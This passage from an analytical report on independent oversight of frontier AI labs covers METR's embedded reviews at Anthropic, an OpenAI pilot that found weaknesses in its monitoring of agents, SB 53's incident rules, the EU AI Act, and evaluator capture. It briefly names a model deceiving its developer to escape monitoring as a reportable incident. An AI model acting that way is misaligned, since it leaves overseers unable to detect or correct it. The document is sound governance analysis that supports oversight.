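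This is the closest any arrangement has come to giving independent experts ongoing access. The ban on customer data leaves a large gap because most misuse by customers would show up in that data. The ban on privileged material could create another gap if the company had its lawyers run every investigation.

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication, though it made no redactions. They could draw only on the company's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, was based on much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it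 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment nearly four months after that date.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. So standing access revealed something that outside testing could not. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

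OpenAI's closest equivalent is a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two worked under escort by OpenAI's staff and found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't checked its claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards.

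### What the law requires

California's SB 53, now in force, requires developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days. It covers only a few kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under this law. Any report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to Australia.

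SB 53 also obliges large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the strength of this obligation depends largely on what companies commit to in them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks let a company "consider" pausing development without saying who would decide, which makes the commitment hard to violate. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so some may do more in practice.

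Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but SB 53 does not require them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and a separate Senate draft are still proposals. Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It has issued its first binding requests, and a company that gives a false answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act applies to models on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that companies use only internally.

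| Arrangement | Status | Requirements it meets | Requirements it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four developers | Pilot finished | Outside experts; access to internal models for a month | Standing access; a duty to take part or report |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Running since October 2026 | Standing access; outside experts; a right to publish | A legal right to stay; customer data |
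| California's SB 53 | In force | A duty to report some incidents | Outside access; rules on keeping logs |
| Illinois' audits | From 2028 | Independent audits | Any outside check before then |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Compulsory access; independence; a duty to report | Standing access; perhaps models never sold |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | A promise to use outside auditors or evaluators | Anything a court could enforce |

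### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Each outsider who can reach the weights is one more target for hackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and later probed its systems. Their probing included a failed attempt to get internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they saw nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses.

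The usual way to keep sensitive material from leaving is to let evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as OpenAI did in its pilot. This protects the weights well enough, but it also lets the company see what the evaluators are looking at, which matters if they suspect the company itself. Secure chips could address this by letting an auditor run tests that the company can't watch on a model the auditor can't copy. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

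Trade secrets are harder, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and evidence of danger. From how much computing a developer devotes to its own AI researchers, rivals can learn about its strategy and the public can learn how fast it is handing research over to machines. Charnock and colleagues would also apply their rule of public summaries to such figures, and where no summary is possible they would have the figures go to regulators or auditors in confidence. To stop evaluators carrying secrets to competitors, the companies have discussed barring them from working at two developers at once. METR's team at Anthropic is also walled off from its colleagues, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

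These measures answer most of the objection, but readers of a redacted report must still take METR's word that the hidden part supports its conclusion. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check this.

### Cost and capture

A shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle to permanent oversight than cost. One of the more demanding audits would cost $5 million a year, as much as OpenAI was spending every ten days to search its old logs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. AI can do much of the reading, but someone has to decide what to look for and check the results. METR's six people will have to leave most of Anthropic's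 work unexamined, so the company shouldn't be able to choose which parts they read.

The objection with the most precedent is capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Auditors in other industries often have to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator working only for them would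 struggle to meet such a limit, since even six equal clients would each provide about 17% of its income.

In May 2026 METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. This is some evidence against capture, but it comes from one company that wanted a reputation for openness.

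A legal right of access would help more than any rule about fees, because a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by ending its access. But the evaluator would then depend on the government, and a president can weaken an overseer, as happened to the privacy board that lost all but one of its members in 2025. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit body supervise the auditors using government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation. At the highest level of auditing they propose, several unconnected teams would audit the same company, so a developer or government would have to capture all of them.
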